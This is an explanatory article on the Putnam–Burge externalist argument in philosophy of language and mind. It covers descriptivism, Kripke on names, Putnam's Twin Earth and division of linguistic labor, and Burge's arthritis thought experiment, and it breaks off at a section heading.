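# The Putnam–Burge argument that concepts depend on environment and community

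## The view under attack: concepts as descriptions in the mind

The Putnam–Burge argument, in the philosophy of language and mind, is that what people mean by their words, and even what they think, depends partly on the stuff in their surroundings and the way other speakers talk. The American philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave the argument its classic form. In 1975, Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes hold a liquid that looks like water but has a different chemistry, and in 1979, Burge imagined a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. If they are right, a person can think about water or arthritis without being able to define either, and while holding false beliefs about what the words cover.

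Putnam and Burge were both arguing against an older and very natural view. It holds that to have a concept is to carry a description in one's mind, and that the concept applies to whatever fits the description. Explaining this view requires a few terms from logic.

### Extension, intension and content

The extension of a term is the set of things the term is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Putnam (1975), in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, acknowledged two complications with this definition. First, a word can have more than one sense, and "rabbit" can also mean a coward. Second, a mathematical set either contains an object or does not, but nobody can say exactly where trees end and shrubs begin. Putnam set both complications aside, as most philosophers do.

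If every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa, then the phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but differ in meaning. Meaning must therefore involve something besides extension, which logicians call the intension. Traditionally, a term's intension is the condition a thing must meet for the term to apply, such as having a heart or having a kidney. Textbooks often explain "intension" as the concept that goes with a term, but Putnam complained that this only replaces one vague word with another.

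Lumen Learning's open textbook chapter *Concepts and Content* defines a concept, in the usual philosophical sense, as a constituent of thought. The content of a thought is what the person thinks, which English reports with a "that" clause. The belief that a frog is a creature with a heart and the belief that it is a creature with a kidney have different contents, because someone can hold the first and have no opinion about the second, even though the two phrases apply to exactly the same animals. Content also determines what it takes for a belief to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, a belief represents the world as being a certain way and is true when the world is that way.

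### Descriptivism

The view is clearest in the case of proper names. John Stuart Mill held that a name has a bearer and no descriptive meaning. "Dartmouth" may suggest a town at the mouth of the river Dart, but if the river changed its course, people could properly go on calling the town Dartmouth. Mill did not explain how a speaker's use of a name gets attached to one particular thing, such as Napoleon, whom nobody alive can point at. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, two founders of modern logic, used descriptions to explain this. Asked whom she means by "Napoleon", a speaker will answer with something like "the emperor of the French who lost at Waterloo". On the Frege–Russell view, that description is the sense of the name, and the name refers to whoever fits it. The philosopher Saul Kripke set out to refute this view in *Naming and Necessity*, lectures he gave in 1970, but he still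 called the reasons for it "really very powerful".

The same account applies to general words. In an example from Wikforss's *Semantic Externalism and Psychological Externalism*, speakers associate "lemon" with a yellow colour, a tart taste and a certain kind of peel. On this view, a thing is a lemon if and only if it has these features, and two speakers with the same list mean the same by the word. Rudolf Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and synonymy in natural languages*, wanted a notion of intension that linguists could use in fieldwork. He argued that it applies even to a robot, so nothing in it need be psychological in the old sense. On his account, a speaker who wants to know whether a word applies to an object must first know the general condition for applying the word, and then check whether the object meets it.

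Frege and Carnap both denied that meanings are private mental items, since many people can grasp the same one. Putnam's observation was that they nonetheless treated the grasping as something that happens in one person's psychology. Two assumptions therefore stayed in place:

1. To know what a term means is simply to be in a particular psychological state.
2. The intension of a term determines its extension, so that two terms with the same intension cannot differ in what they are true of.

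Together, these assumptions imply that a speaker's psychological state determines what their words apply to. If two speakers are in exactly the same psychological state, then by the first assumption they grasp the same intension, and by the second their words apply to the same things. Putnam remarked that no one had ever argued for the second assumption; people had found it obvious.

Descriptivism explained a good deal. "Hesperus" is an old name for a bright body in the evening sky and "Phosphorus" for one in the morning sky, and both are the planet Venus. It is trivial that Hesperus is Hesperus, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If the meaning of each name is a description, the difference is easy to understand, because what astronomers discovered was that the body they saw in the evening was the one they saw in the morning. Descriptivism also makes sense of doubts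 about existence. A person who asks whether Aristotle existed is asking whether anyone fits what people say of Aristotle. On this account, communication succeeds when the hearer grasps the same condition as the speaker. Learning a word means picking up that condition, which is why a child who has learned "lemon" can apply it to fruit she has never seen.

Frege himself noticed a difficulty about communication. One speaker may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and the teacher of Alexander the Great, and another as Alexander's teacher from Stagira, so they attach different senses to the name. Frege thought this was tolerable in ordinary talk as long as both senses pick out the same man, but still a fault that a perfect language would not have. A second difficulty arises for a single speaker. If "Aristotle" simply meant "the teacher of Alexander", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be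 a truism, but it is a historical claim that could turn out to be false.

The standard repair, which Kripke traced to Ludwig Wittgenstein, John Searle and P. F. Strawson, was to replace the single description with a cluster. In Kripke's formulation, which was more careful than those of the theory's defenders, each property that a speaker believes X to have gets a weight, with zero for the irrelevant ones. The name "X" refers to the one object that has most of these properties by weight. If no single object does, the name refers to nothing. The speaker can know without investigation that X, if X exists, has most of the properties. This theory is much harder to refute than the original because it allows a speaker to be wrong about several of X's properties.

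The cluster theory also has a stronger and a weaker version. On the stronger version, the cluster of descriptions gives the meaning of the name. It would then be impossible for Aristotle to have done none of the things people credit him with. Kripke thought this plainly wrong, because Aristotle might have gone into another line of work and would still have been Aristotle. On the weaker version, the cluster only fixes who the bearer is, and the name then stands for that man even when we talk about other lives he might have led. This version avoids this objection, but it loses the neat explanations of "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and "Moses did not exist", which relied on the descriptions being what the names mean.

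### Ignorance and error

Kripke needed a different argument against the weaker version. It relies on the fact that most speakers know little about the things they can name, and that much of what they think they know is wrong.

The first problem is that speakers often know too little to single out the person they are naming. Many people asked who Cicero was will say "a famous Roman orator", without supposing that Rome had only one. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may be able to say only that he is "a physicist or something", which is equally true of Murray Gell-Mann. The cluster of descriptions in such a speaker's head picks out no one in particular, so the theory implies that the name refers to nobody when this speaker uses it. Yet the speaker seems able to ask whether Feynman is still alive. Descriptions that look more specific are often circular. Many people can say that Einstein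 discovered the theory of relativity, but if asked what that theory is, they will say that it is Einstein's.

The argument from error uses a fictional story about the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people who know his name know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt then uniquely fits the description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." So on the descriptivist view, everyone who has ever said "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" was talking about Schmidt, and was right. Kripke judged that they were talking about Gödel and were mistaken.

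Kripke also had a real example to support the Schmidt story, which a reader might distrust as contrived. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first. The cluster theory implies that when these people say "Peano discovered the axioms," they are stating a trivial truth about Dedekind, when in fact they are repeating a common misconception about Peano. This is better evidence than the Schmidt story because no one has to imagine a fraud to recognize the mistake. Kripke also recalled often hearing that Einstein's most famous achievement was the invention of the atomic bomb.

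Descriptivists could reply that "Gödel" means the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof. Kripke answered that attributing a proof to Gödel already requires referring to him, so if everyone in a community fixed the reference this way, the name would never come to refer to anyone. Descriptivists could also say that a name sometimes refers to whoever fits the description, a proposal Kripke discussed in a footnote. When a lecturer says "Gödel uses a diagonal argument at this step", perhaps she is talking about whoever wrote the proof, even if that was Schmidt. Kripke granted that she may be interested in the real author, but he doubted that the name's reference changes, because she would withdraw her statement if she learned that Schmidt wrote the proof.

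### A name passed from speaker to speaker

Kripke suggested that a name's history, rather than a description, connects it to the person it names. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, other people meet him or hear of him, and the name spreads "from link to link as if by a chain". A speaker at the far end refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to him. She need not remember where she heard the name, and may even misremember. Kripke imagined a speaker who picked up "Cicero" from people discussing the orator, but who later thinks he got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy. He still refers to the orator, because the actual chain determines the reference, whatever he believes about it.

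Each new speaker in the chain must intend to use the name for the same thing as the person who passed it on. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has no such intention. Even this condition may not be enough. If a teacher makes up a story about a "George Smith" who squared the circle, and a neighbour happens to have that name, the pupils have probably not acquired a false belief about the neighbour. Kripke admitted that he had no complete set of conditions and claimed only to offer a better picture. He also allowed that some chains start with a description. The astronomer Le Verrier inferred that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbits of others, and if he named it Neptune before anyone had seen it, he fixed the name's reference by description.

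According to *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, descriptivists explain reference by the psychology of individual speakers, whereas Kripke explains it by facts about a linguistic community. This difference matters for the later debate. On Kripke's account, two people could be alike in every internal detail and still refer to different men by "Gödel", because the name reached them through different chains of speakers.

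### The duplicate test

Philosophers have turned that possibility into a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on narrow content illustrates with a penny. An exact duplicate of the penny must have the same shape, because shape is intrinsic to the penny, but it need not share a non-intrinsic property such as being in someone's pocket. Applied to thoughts, the test is whether an exact duplicate of a thinker, in whatever surroundings, must think thoughts with the same content.

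Internalism is the view that two people who are exactly alike inside must have thoughts with the same content. Externalism is the view that at least some of their contents can differ. Content that such duplicates must share is called narrow, and content that can differ between them is called wide. Burge calls internalism "individualism" and his own view "anti-individualism". In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), he associates the individual-centred approach with an "elderly Cartesian tradition". René Descartes supposed that all his experiences and beliefs might be the same even if the outside world were nothing like what he took it to be. Most people would probably side with him at first. Among philosophers, externalism is now more popular, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*.

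Internalists accept that the world causes people to think what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* compares this to cancer, which radiation can cause but which is still an internal state of the body. Externalists use the example of sunburn, which the same encyclopedia's *Externalism About the Mind* credits to Donald Davidson. A patch of red skin counts as sunburn only if the sun produced it. An identical patch with another cause is not sunburn, even though sunburn is entirely on the skin. Externalists think that some beliefs resemble sunburn in this respect, so they need not hold that beliefs are located outside the head.

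The definition has two problems. First, a rule that assigned the content "2+2=4" to every thought would give duplicates the same content, so internalists must claim more than that some rule does this. According to a critical notice of their book *Narrow Content*, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne therefore require narrow content to meet further conditions. Second, Wikforss notes that "inside" cannot just mean "under the skin", because "meningitis" names a condition of the body and an externalist could say about it just what Putnam said about water. These problems matter to anyone who wants an exact theory, but they hardly affect the main examples, where the difference is in the liquid in a lake or in how other people speak.

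### Words, meanings and thoughts

Claims about what words refer to, what they mean and what people think are easy to confuse. Kripke's cases bear most directly on reference. A difference in reference does not by itself prove a difference in meaning. When two people each say "I am hungry", the word "I" refers to a different person each time but has the same meaning. Anyone who concludes that duplicates can mean different things by "water" needs a reason to think that "water" does not work like "I".

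A difference in meaning also doesn't automatically bring a difference in thought. On Wikforss's reading, Putnam held that duplicates can mean different things by "water" while being psychologically the same. Burge held that their thoughts differ too. Arguments from meaning to thought usually rely on "that" clauses. If the sentence after "she believes that" gives the content of her belief, and that sentence means something different in her duplicate's language, then the contents of their beliefs would seem to differ too. Philosophers still dispute this step from meaning to thought. *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited* (Dierig 2025) argues that Burge's own argument from Putnam's Twin Earth case to a conclusion about thought fails, but that a different argument from the same case succeeds.

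## Putnam: the world and the experts fix what words mean

In the early 1960s, Putnam and two of his former students, Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, worked together at MIT and thought that a word gets its meaning from a set of rules that every competent speaker implicitly knows. This was a version of the view Putnam is now famous for attacking. In *O Desenvolvimento do Externalismo Semântico*, the Portuguese version of a 2011 lecture, Putnam (2016) recalled what changed his mind. While planning a course in 1967, he remembered that John Locke had defined gold partly by the fact that it dissolves in aqua regia. Putnam did not know what aqua regia was, so this could hardly be part of what he meant by "gold". The only rule he could find that ordinary speakers did know was that gold is a metal, which is also true of tin.

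Putnam was lecturing on a new theory by 1968, and he thought of the Twin Earth story in December 1972. He published a short version of the argument in *Meaning and reference* (Putnam, 1973) and the long version two years later. The argument deals mainly with words for natural kinds, which are classes such as water, gold or tigers whose members seem to share an underlying nature. His work on such words, and on theoretical terms in science, won him the Rolf Schock Prize, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Hilary Putnam* (2011).

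### Why the two assumptions conflict with the cases

Descriptivism rests on two assumptions: that knowing what a term means is just being in a certain psychological state, and that a term's intension determines its extension. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) argued that no notion of meaning can satisfy both. He did not try to refute either assumption alone.

The claim depends on what counts as a psychological state. According to Putnam, traditional philosophers assumed that a genuine psychological state never requires the existence of anyone except the person who is in it, an assumption he called methodological solipsism. Much ordinary talk about the mind conflicts with this assumption. If Anna is jealous of Ben, then Ben exists, so a methodological solipsist has to replace jealousy with some state that Anna could be in even if she had hallucinated Ben. Putnam called states that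 meet the restriction narrow, and states like ordinary jealousy wide. He thought the restriction was bad for psychology and cited its "three centuries of failure", but he did not support that remark. His argument does not depend on it, because he granted his opponents the restriction and took their first assumption to be about narrow states.

Read this way, the two assumptions predict that speakers in the same narrow state apply a word to the same things. A defender of the assumptions cannot avoid this prediction by saying that two such speakers might attach different intensions to the word, because knowing what a word means includes knowing which intension it has. For example, a person who understands "wheel" but does not know that the German "Rad" means the same does not know what "Rad" means.

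Two speakers who share a narrow state but whose word applies to different things would refute the prediction, and at least one assumption would then have to be false. Putnam described three such pairs.

### Water in 1750

In the first story, a planet called Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth. Some of its people speak English, but its lakes and oceans contain a liquid with a long, complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortened to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody can tell XYZ from water. It tastes the same and quenches thirst, and people on Twin Earth call it "water". Visitors from Earth would assume at first that the word means the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

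A descriptivist can accept this much, since people who know some chemistry have different beliefs on the two planets. Putnam therefore moved the story back to about 1750, before chemists on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar1 is a typical English speaker on Earth, and Oscar2 is his counterpart on Twin Earth. Whatever Oscar1 believes about water, Oscar2 believes about the liquid he calls "water". We can even suppose that they have exactly the same feelings and inner monologue. Putnam concluded that Oscar1's word applied to H2O and Oscar2's to XYZ, just as it did on each planet in 1950. On this view, if Oscar1 had pointed at a lake on Twin Earth and said "That's water", he would have been wrong, though nobody alive could have corrected him. If Putnam was right, the Oscars are a counterexample to the descriptivist's prediction.

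The story has an obvious flaw. The human body is about 60% water, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so a man whose body contains H2O and a man whose body contains XYZ cannot be exact duplicates. Burge (1982), in *Other Bodies*, conceded the point and gave the usual repair, which is to use a word for something that isn't in the speaker's body, such as "aluminum" or "elm". Putnam's own answer was that the Oscars need not be physical replicas, as long as their brains are sufficiently alike in the systems that let them use words properly.

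Others have objected that no compound could behave exactly like water and have a different chemistry. Putnam replied that what matters is what we would say if there were one. He also offered a version that avoids the problem, in which the liquid on Twin Earth is half water and half a tasteless, harmless fluid that does nothing for thirst. People there would have to drink more of it, but he doubted that they would notice or think it relevant to what "water" means. He pointed out that the British used to eat ten times as much chocolate as Americans, and nobody concluded that they meant something else by "chocolate". This version is more plausible chemically but less convincing, because a visitor from Earth might reasonably call the mixture diluted water.

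### Aluminum and molybdenum

In his next example, Putnam supposed that only an expert can tell an aluminum pan from a molybdenum one. He admitted that he did not know whether this was true, or whether anyone could make a pan out of molybdenum. He used his own ignorance as evidence, since he had the word "molybdenum" but knew almost nothing about the metal. On this version of Twin Earth, molybdenum is as common as aluminum is on Earth, and the two metals' names are switched. People there cook in molybdenum pans and call them "aluminum".

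An Oscar who knows no metallurgy could be in the same psychological state on either planet when he says "aluminum", yet his word applies to aluminum on Earth and to molybdenum on Twin Earth. Any metallurgist from Earth could easily tell that the pans on Twin Earth were molybdenum, whereas in the water story nobody on either planet in 1750 could have told water from XYZ.

### Elm and beech

Putnam's third case is his own use of the words "elm" and "beech." He could not tell the two trees apart, and he admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he used the words, "elm" still referred to elms and "beech" to beeches. If his two concepts were the same, they cannot be what gave the words different extensions. Most people can find a similar pair in their own vocabulary.

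An opponent might insist that there was some difference in Putnam's mind after all, such as his knowing that the two trees have different names. Putnam replied by bringing back Twin Earth, this time with the words "elm" and "beech" switched and with a duplicate of himself who matches him molecule for molecule. He thought it absurd to say that the duplicate's psychological state differs at all from his own, but the duplicate means beech when he says "elm". Here Putnam wrote that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". Decades later, he replaced the planet with an island where people speak a dialect of English and call beeches "elms".

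### Two kinds of dependence

The water case and the elm case support different conclusions, and someone could accept either without the other. In 1750 the liquids on the two planets differ, but people use the word "water" in the same way. Putnam said explicitly that neither planet had experts on the matter, so Oscar1 cannot have been relying on one, and only his environment can explain the difference in meaning. (Putnam thought one could treat later chemists as experts for speakers in 1750, but he did not pursue the idea.) With elms and beeches, the two planets have the same trees and only the use of the words differs, so other speakers must explain the difference in meaning. The aluminum case changes both the supply of metals and their names, so it cannot separate the influence of the environment from that of other speakers.

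Burge avoided the 1750 version because he found it harder to interpret. In his retelling, scientists on each planet already know the formula, and the two ordinary speakers have not heard of it. This makes the verdict easier to accept, but the experts' knowledge could then help explain the difference in meaning, so the 1750 version is the one to use for judging whether the environment matters by itself.

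### The same liquid

The verdict about 1750 could be challenged on the grounds that "water" may have then applied to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, including XYZ, and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam answered with an account of how people explain such words. Suppose a woman points to a glass and says, "This liquid is called water." She assumes that the glass holds the same liquid as most of what she and others have been calling "water". If it turns out to hold gin, she will withdraw the explanation. If her assumption is correct, something counts as water if and only if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass.

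Putnam wrote this relation as "same_L". Two samples stand in it if they are both liquids and agree in their important physical properties. Finding out whether they do may take a great deal of research, and later research can reverse the answer. A speaker in 1750 could therefore intend "water" to cover whatever is the same liquid as the contents of Lake Michigan, without being able to check. She would have called XYZ "water", though her descendants in 1850 would not have. On Putnam's account, the word kept its meaning, and she would have been mistaken about XYZ.

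Putnam's account also allows for cases where the samples share no single hidden structure. If the samples of water had turned out to have nothing in common beneath the surface, their surface features would have determined what counted as water. Something like this has happened with certain diseases, whose typical cases share only a cluster of symptoms. "Jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with quite different chemistry. If H2O and XYZ had both been plentiful on Earth, Putnam thought, we would say there are two kinds of water.

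Putnam also granted that which properties are important depends on people's interests. "Water" sometimes means the chemically pure substance and sometimes the stuff in Lake Michigan, and someone who uses XYZ as water may call it "water". He thought that people normally care most about what a liquid is made of. Critics can therefore ask whether people in 1750 had that interest. Some also doubt that chemistry provides a single standard for whether two samples are the same liquid.

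### Two readings of "this is water"

Putnam made the account more precise by using possible worlds, that is, complete ways things might have been. Imagine that a speaker points to the same glass in two worlds and says, "This is water." In the actual world, W1, the glass contains H2O. In W2 it contains XYZ, which is the stuff that people there call "water". Her explanation could work in either of these ways:

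(1′) For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the thing she calls "this" in W.

(2′) For every world W and every x in W, x is water if and only if x is the same liquid as the thing she calls "this" in the actual world, W1.

In (1′) each world has its own standard, so water is H2O in W1 and XYZ in W2. In (2′) the liquid in the glass in the actual world is the standard for every world, so the XYZ in W2 is not water, whatever people there call it. This compares a liquid in one world with a liquid in another, just as we compare heights across worlds when we say that a boy could have grown as tall as his father actually is.

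Putnam chose (2′) for two reasons. People in W2 stand in the same relation to us as people on Twin Earth, so he thought the same verdict should apply to both. He also thought that (2′) is what a speaker intends: when she wonders what would have happened if the lakes had held something else, her standard for water is still the liquid that is actually in them. The parallel with Twin Earth is less decisive than he suggested, because the verdict on Oscar1 and Oscar2 is compatible with either formula. Twin Earth is a planet in our own world, where the standard is H2O, so (1′) also implies that the XYZ there is not water. The choice between the formulas therefore rests on the speaker's intention.

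If (2′) is right and the liquid in the glass is H2O, then water is H2O in every possible world. In Kripke's terminology, "water" is a rigid designator, a term that refers to the same thing in every world where it refers to anything. People could still have experiences that would convince them that water isn't H2O, and reflection alone would not have revealed its composition. Putnam concluded that it is conceivable but not logically possible that water isn't H2O. He also compared "water" to words such as "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where, although Burge denies that "water" works like this.

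Putnam later gave up much of this. McDowell reports in *Externalism without Essentialism* that by 1980 Putnam thought it too strong to say that water is H2O in all possible worlds, and that by 1990 he rejected the whole idea of metaphysical necessity. In his prize lecture, Putnam added that "water is H2O" is not strictly true, because ordinary water is a quantum-mechanical superposition of H2O, H4O2, H6O3 and so on. He never withdrew his verdict on Twin Earth, though McDowell argues that he no longer had good grounds for it.

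### Archimedes' gold

Putnam had a second example of people using a word for something they could not fully identify. Suppose a piece of metal, X, would have passed every test for gold available to Archimedes, but modern chemists can easily tell it from gold. Archimedes would have called it *chrysos*, the Greek word for gold. In Putnam's view he would have been mistaken, because the Greek word had the same extension as the English one. Operationalists disagree because they hold that "gold" means whatever passes the tests in use at the time, which implies that X was gold in Archimedes' day but is not gold now.

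Putnam held that we are entitled to say Archimedes was wrong to call X gold, using the best theory we have. Some philosophers deny that our theory and his describe the same independent world. Putnam advised them to stop talking about extension, since a term's extension is what the term is true of, and they do not accept truth in that sense. They can still say that Archimedes was justified in calling X gold and that we would not be.

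Operationalists also dislike claims that nobody could have checked, and Archimedes apparently had no way to discover his mistake. Putnam thought this objection was exaggerated. X might have separated into two metals when melted, or vaporized at a different temperature from gold. If someone had shown Archimedes these experiments, he could have seen, without any modern theory, that X behaved differently from the other things he called gold, and he would have begun to doubt that it was gold.

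The reply assumes that Archimedes would have cared. He might have said that X had every property a thing needs to be gold, however it behaved in a furnace. Putnam admitted that he could not be certain how ancient Greek words worked, and claimed only that there is no serious doubt about modern English ones. Some evidence supports his caution. McDowell cites the historian G. E. R. Lloyd on experiments in which Aristotle collected the vapour from heated wine and called the resulting liquid "water" as readily as he did the liquid from seawater. Lloyd warns that to call this a mistake is to read modern ideas about pure substances into the text.

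Putnam had a further reason, from physics, for resisting the operationalist. In the nineteenth century, physicists defined kinetic energy as half the mass times the square of the velocity, ½mv². Einstein's theory adds a correction that is tiny at low speeds. If the definition fixed what the term referred to, physicists in 1899 and 1905 would have been talking about different quantities. Putnam found it much more plausible that they were talking about the same quantity and that the later physicists understood it better.

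Putnam thought that most nouns work in this way, including some that seem easy to define. Following the philosopher Rogers Albritton, he imagined that scientists cut open some pencils, find nerves, and then watch the pencils spawn. People could say, "Pencils have turned out to be organisms," so "pencil" cannot simply mean a tool that someone made for writing. But Putnam conceded that people could also say that there are no pencils. He also accepted that a few words, such as "hunter", do have a definition.

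### The division of linguistic labor

Gold matters to many people who could not identify it. Some wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a ring is really gold. Having everyone learn the test would be a waste of effort. Putnam argued that this division of labor brings with it a division of linguistic labor. Everyone who has a use for gold needs the word "gold", but most can rely on others to determine what it applies to. The community as a whole has the methods for recognizing gold, and most of its members know only a small part of them.

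Putnam hypothesized that every linguistic community has at least some terms whose criteria only some speakers know, and that the other speakers' use of those terms depends on "structured cooperation" with the ones who know. Some words, such as "chair", don't require this division of linguistic labor, and "water" didn't until the rise of chemistry. Putnam suggested that linguists look for exceptions to his hypothesis among very simple societies. If they found any, the division of linguistic labor would be a product of social development, and if they found none, it might be a basic trait of the species.

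Putnam offered no survey of languages to support his hypothesis that every linguistic community has some terms that depend on experts, but because it requires only "some" such terms, it would be surprising if it were false. The hypothesis is more informative about what fixes a word's extension. When a term depends on experts, only the state of the whole community fixes its extension, not anything the average speaker has learned. Putnam complained that philosophers had thought of words too much as tools like a hammer, which one person can use, and not enough as tools like a steamship, which needs a crew. He left it to the study of language in society to work out how speakers cooperate. He treated Kripke's chain of speakers, in which each person uses a name for whatever the previous one used it for, as a special case of this cooperation.

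Putnam stressed in his lecture that experts also lack fixed definitions and that their tests are sometimes quite wrong. When scientists discover that a supposed piece of gold has a different nature from the great majority of accepted samples, they conclude that it was never gold, even if earlier experts had approved it. Experts are better than other people at finding out what a natural-kind word applies to, but whether they are right depends on the nature of the accepted samples.

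### What a speaker has to know

Although other people and the environment help fix what a word refers to, Putnam thought a speaker must still know something to use it, and how much depends on the word. Someone can use the name "Sanders" correctly while knowing only that somebody is called that, but "tiger" requires more. Suppose a man knows only that tigers are physical objects. He can say truly that tigers have mass, and his word still applies to tigers, because the community fixes its extension. But if he points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger, there is little point in discussing tigers with him.

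Putnam said that a person has *acquired* "tiger" when two conditions hold. He must use the word well enough that others don't say he doesn't know what a tiger is. His place in the world and in his community must also make the word, as he uses it, apply to tigers. A speaker on Twin Earth could have all the same habits but fail the second condition if the striped animals there had a silicon-based chemistry.

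How much a speaker needs to know varies with the word and the culture. English speakers must be able to tell a tiger from a leopard, but they need not be able to tell an elm from a beech. Putnam imagined a tribe that cared more about trees and would say that anyone who mixed up the two did not know the words. An English speaker has to know little more about elms than that they are common deciduous trees. For molybdenum, it may be enough to know that it is a metal.

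Putnam called this required information a stereotype, a conventional idea of a typical member of the kind. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, but tigers are not striped by definition, since there are albino tigers, and the whole species could lose its stripes and still be tigers. A stereotype can even be wrong. As an example, Putnam claimed that people think of gold as yellow although pure gold is nearly white. Pure gold is in fact yellow, so the example fails, but his mistake still illustrates his theory, since nobody would deny that he had acquired the word "gold".

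Putnam also described a test for a stereotype. An adult who speaks excellent English pretends never to have come across the word "tiger" and asks people what it means. If stripes are part of the stereotype, most people will mention them. Putnam did not carry out the test, because he was confident he knew what he and other speakers would say.

### A description of meaning in four parts

Putnam could now say what should replace the old idea of meaning. He did not look for an object for the word "meaning" to stand for. He proposed instead a standard form for describing what a word means, with at least four entries. For "water", it looks roughly like this:

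| Syntactic markers | Semantic markers | Stereotype | Extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| mass noun, concrete | natural kind, liquid | colourless, transparent, tasteless, thirst-quenching | H2O, give or take impurities |

Syntactic markers give the word's grammatical category. Semantic markers give very general classifications, the ones people would find hardest to revise. It is easy to imagine a tiger without stripes, but much harder to imagine that tigers are not animals. These markers and the stereotype describe what an individual speaker knows, but the extension does not. Putnam wrote "H2O" in the last column, for extension, without claiming that the speaker or anyone else in the community knows any chemistry. For Oscar2 on Twin Earth, the first three columns would be the same and the last would be XYZ.

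Putnam kept the assumption that meaning determines extension, but only by making extension part of the meaning. He rejected the assumption that a speaker's psychological state determines what his words mean. The philosopher David Lewis instead left extension out of the meaning, so that "water" means the same on both planets but applies to different liquids, much as "I" has one meaning but refers to different people. Putnam objected that "elm" and "beech" would then have the same meaning for a speaker like himself. The Twin Earth cases alone do not rule out Lewis's view, since they show at most that the two assumptions cannot both be true.

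Putnam's choice has an awkward result of its own. Suppose that Oscar speaks English and German and knows as little about trees as Putnam did. "Beech" and the German "Buche" have the same entries in all four columns, so they are exact synonyms for him, but he may not know this. He can believe that a labelled tree is a "beech" and have no opinion about whether it is a "Buche". Putnam accepted this result. The example also shows that his four columns leave out part of how Oscar thinks of the tree.

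In 1975 Putnam still allowed that Oscar1 and Oscar2 might have exactly the same thoughts. By the time of his prize lecture, he had dropped this idea and held that neither the meaning of "gold" nor the thought that gold has become expensive is in a person's head.

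## Burge: thoughts themselves depend on the community

In *Individualism and the mental* (1979), Burge argued that people who are alike inside can differ in what they think just because the people around them use a word differently. His example is more ordinary than Putnam's distant planet with its strange chemistry. A patient is mistaken about a disease, and his doctor corrects him.

### The patient and his thigh

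Burge's thought experiment has three steps. In the first, a man has many ordinary beliefs about arthritis. He thinks, correctly, that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

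In the second step, we imagine the same man living through the same physical events from birth, but in a community that uses the word differently. He has the same diseases, pains and inner monologue, and he hears and says the same sounds at the same times. Either way, he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody ever told him whether it applies to thighs. But in the imagined community, doctors, dictionary writers and informed laymen also use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints. Perhaps nobody there has singled out what we call arthritis, or perhaps they have another word for it that few laymen use.

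The third step is an interpretation of the second. Burge held that the patient's counterpart in the imagined community has no beliefs about arthritis as such. Neither the counterpart's word "arthritis" nor any of his other words means arthritis, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the concept. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, or even that his father had arthritis. He believes something else, which is true. Their thighs are in exactly the same condition, yet the patient's belief about his thigh is false and his counterpart's is true, so they can hardly be the same belief. The two consultations would then go differently, but that doesn't matter, since we could suppose that the man dies as soon as he has voiced his fear.

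Burge's argument depends on a feature of belief reports. Al may believe that many masts are made of aluminum without believing that many masts are made of the thirteenth element in the periodic table, although these are the same metal. A word occurs *obliquely* in a report when replacing it with another expression for the same thing could turn a true report into a false one. Burge took words in this position to specify how a person thinks of something, and so to give the content of the thought. With that in place, the argument runs as follows:

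1. The patient believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, and the word "arthritis", occurring obliquely in this report, gives part of the content of his belief.
2. He could have had the same internal history in a community where "arthritis" also applied to ailments outside the joints.
3. In that community, he would have had no beliefs whose content we could correctly give with our word "arthritis".
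4. So the contents of his beliefs would have been different, although he would have been the same inside.
5. So the contents of a person's beliefs do not depend only on what the person is like inside.

Premise 2 is hard to deny, since people could have used the word differently. Premises 1 and 3 are judgements about which belief reports are correct. According to Sawyer's *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism* (2003), this is why Burge did not regard his thought experiments as deductive proofs. He accepted that an internalist could interpret them in other ways, but argued that doing so has serious drawbacks.

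Wikforss has challenged premise 3. Experts sometimes give up what they once regarded as a definition, and this need not change what they are talking about. The two communities might therefore have the same concept of arthritis but different theories about where the disease can occur. The imagined community could even be our own after some medical advance. Sawyer replied that this changes the example, because Burge stipulated that "arthritis" correctly applies only to ailments of the joints. The person telling the story can therefore rule out that the doctors are wrong, even though the people in it may be unable to. This reply seems good as long as accepted use settles what at least some words apply to, and it would be surprising if it never did.

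### Does the patient really believe it?

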